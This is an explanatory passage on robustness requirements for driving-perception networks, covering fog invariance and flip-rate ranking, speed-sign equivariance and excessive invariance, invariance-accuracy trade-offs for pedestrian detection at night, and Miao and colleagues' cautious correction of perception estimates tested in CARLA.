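Two clear pictures show the same road, one with a stopped car 80 m ahead and one without it. If fog hides everything beyond 50 m, both become the same picture. Invariance to fog requires the network to give that foggy picture the same output as each clear one. The network would then have to give both clear pictures the same output, so no accurate network can satisfy the requirement.

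Measuring the flip rate instead of requiring it to be zero gives a misleading ranking. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs of clear and foggy pictures. The road is empty in 950 scenes, and in the other 50 there is a stopped car ahead, hidden by the fog in the foggy picture. Two networks are right on every clear picture. In fog, network G always outputs "road clear" and network H always outputs "cannot see". G's output changes in only 50 pairs, while H's changes in all 1,000. G therefore ranks better, even though it reports a clear road in all 50 foggy pictures where a car is ahead.

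| | Network G | Network H |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 5% | 100% |
| Accuracy in fog | 95% | 0% |
| Stopped cars reported as clear road | 50 | 0 |

G scores better on both measures because the road is usually empty, but it would drive into all 50 stopped cars. For fog this dense, the tester should count only "cannot see" as correct.

That scoring also needs a limit on false alarms, because a network that outputs "cannot see" for every picture satisfies both the fog requirement and the shadow requirement.

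False alerts are a problem because poor visibility is uncommon. Suppose it affects 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving, and a detector recognises 95% of those minutes but gives a false alert in 2% of the others. It gives 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so about two in three alerts are false. A stricter threshold might reduce the false alerts to 50 and the correct ones to 80. Drivers would then get no alert in 20 minutes of poor visibility instead of 5.

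NHTSA asks Tesla for the corresponding counts and for any trade-offs Tesla observed when reducing false detections and the braking they caused. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Too many false alarms are one possible reason, but the letter doesn't give a reason.

### The number on a speed-limit sign

A network can also fail by giving the same output when the output should change. Turning the 30 on a speed-limit sign into an 80 alters only a few strokes, but the output has to change. This is an equivariance requirement, like the one TigAug tests by recolouring a traffic light. On pairs of signs with different numbers, the correct flip rate is 100%.

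High accuracy doesn't rule out this fault. If nearly all the signs reading 30 in the training pictures stand among houses and nearly all those reading 80 stand beside fields, a network can learn to distinguish houses from fields. It could then pass every test that adds a shadow or frost to the sign but fail one that changes the number. That test needs no labels, because if the network reports the same limit after the number changes, at least one of its two answers is wrong.

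Jacobsen and others called this fault excessive invariance in 2019. They found that they could take almost any image from MNIST or ImageNet and alter the part that determines its class without changing a network's internal activity. They attributed this partly to the standard training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to give the right answer but doesn't require it to use all the relevant evidence.

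Training a network to resist small changes can make the fault worse. Consider a grey picture of 32 × 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and suppose that turning the 3 into an 8 darkens 12 pixels by 0.8. The usual distance between two pictures is the square root of the summed squared differences:

*changing the number: √(12 × 0.8²) = 2.8*

*brightening every pixel by 0.1: √(1,024 × 0.1²) = 3.2*

A requirement that the network's answer stay the same within a distance of 3.2 covers the harmless change in brightness, but it also forbids the network from changing its answer when the number on the sign changes, so an accurate network must violate it. Even a distance of 1.4 is too large if the network must read both signs correctly, because it would then have to give both answers for the picture halfway between them.

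Tramèr and others demonstrated this conflict in 2020 by making small changes to images that altered the class according to human labellers. Networks trained or certified to resist changes of that size kept their old answers. A certificate of robustness can therefore guarantee a wrong answer. Engineers can avoid the conflict by requiring invariance to specific changes, such as brightness or a shadow, instead of to every change below a certain size.

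### Fewer pedestrians at night

Some researchers train networks to be invariant in a statistical sense. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that turn an input into an internal representation Z and use it to predict an answer Y. Z should contain as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about another feature A, such as whether it is night.

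For classification, mutual information measures how much knowing the representation Z reduces the uncertainty about Y or A. The ideal representation keeps all the information about Y and none about A, but it may not exist if Y and A are correlated.

A simple example shows the cost. Suppose half of a set of street pictures were taken at night, and pedestrians appear in 30% of the day pictures and 10% of the night ones. A perfect detector reports pedestrians three times as often by day, so its output carries information about the time of day. To remove that information, the detector must report pedestrians at the same rate, q, in both halves. If q is between 10% and 30%, it must miss some pedestrians by day and report some that aren't there at night:

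*error rate ≥ ½ × (0.30 − q) + ½ × (q − 0.10) = 0.10.*

Any q outside that range gives a higher minimum. Independence from the time of day therefore lowers accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. With q at 10%, the detector would miss at least two of every three pedestrians by day.

Zhao and colleagues identify exactly which combinations of accuracy and independence are possible for numerical outputs, but only some of the possible combinations for classification. Developers can use these results to show that a training method falls short of what is possible.

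Requiring unchanged output on matched pairs doesn't have this drawback. Darkening a street scene leaves the pedestrians where they are, so a perfect detector gives the same output for both versions as long as the pedestrians remain visible. Its flip rate is zero, even though its output on the original collection depends strongly on the time of day.

A detector's output can also be statistically independent of the light even if its answers often change when the light does, just as classifier D kept its accuracy while its answers changed. If the detector reports pedestrians in 200 of 1,000 scenes when the scenes are light, and in a different 200 when they are dark, its output carries no information about the light. But its answer changes in 400 of the scenes, a flip rate of 40%.

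The two requirements conflict in the street pictures because darkness and pedestrians are correlated there. If a tester makes a light and a dark version of every scene, the correlation disappears, and a detector with a flip rate of zero is also independent of the light. If a supplier describes a network as invariant to darkness, an engineer should therefore ask whether the supplier compared matched pairs or only overall rates.

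### Giving the controller the riskiest plausible estimate

The car still has to act when its perception becomes unreliable. TaxiNet's guard discards doubtful pictures, whereas Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, adjust the network's estimates to be more cautious. They tested this on a simulated car that follows another car and stays in its lane, using two networks, YOLO to find the car ahead and LaneNet to find the lane.

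Miao and colleagues start from an estimate and look for the set of true states that could have produced it. This reverses the kind of perception contract derived for TaxiNet, which starts from the true state. They learned these sets from about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states collected in 20 kinds of simulated weather. They used a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of possible answers instead of a single one.

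Suppose the estimate places the car ahead at 40 m, and the learned set for that estimate runs from 25 to 45 m. The correction passes the riskiest value, 25 m, to the controller, which responds as if the car were that close. Dense fog should produce wider sets and therefore more cautious driving. Miao and colleagues' method works with an existing perception network, while another group has designed a network that outputs a set of possible states itself.

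They prove that the corrected system stays safe under three assumptions:

- the controller is safe when perception is perfect
- the true state always lies in the learned set
- any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The last assumption is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead. The model does not include a car behind. If one followed closely, the assumption could fail, because braking for an obstacle that is further away than assumed could cause a rear-end collision.

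Miao and colleagues combined three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With YOLO and LaneNet, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or with the car out of its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%). The count by controller is:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Safe with correction |
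|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The 33 recovered scenarios took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so the car didn't avoid collisions just by driving very slowly. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to true states that fell outside the learned sets. The controller evidently matters too, perhaps because each controller steers the car through different states.

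On test data, the learned set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the misses were independent, a 100-step run would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of having none. Misses probably come in clusters, which makes a run without any more likely, but the proof may still not cover many of the 33 successful runs, whose safety was observed in experiments.

The experiments also took place entirely in CARLA, and the simulated car measured distances with a depth camera rather than relying on ordinary cameras alone. In fog thicker than any in the training data, the learned sets for the estimates could be too narrow, and the car would then brake too late. The correction therefore needs a separate check that detects such fog and makes the car slow down or stop.
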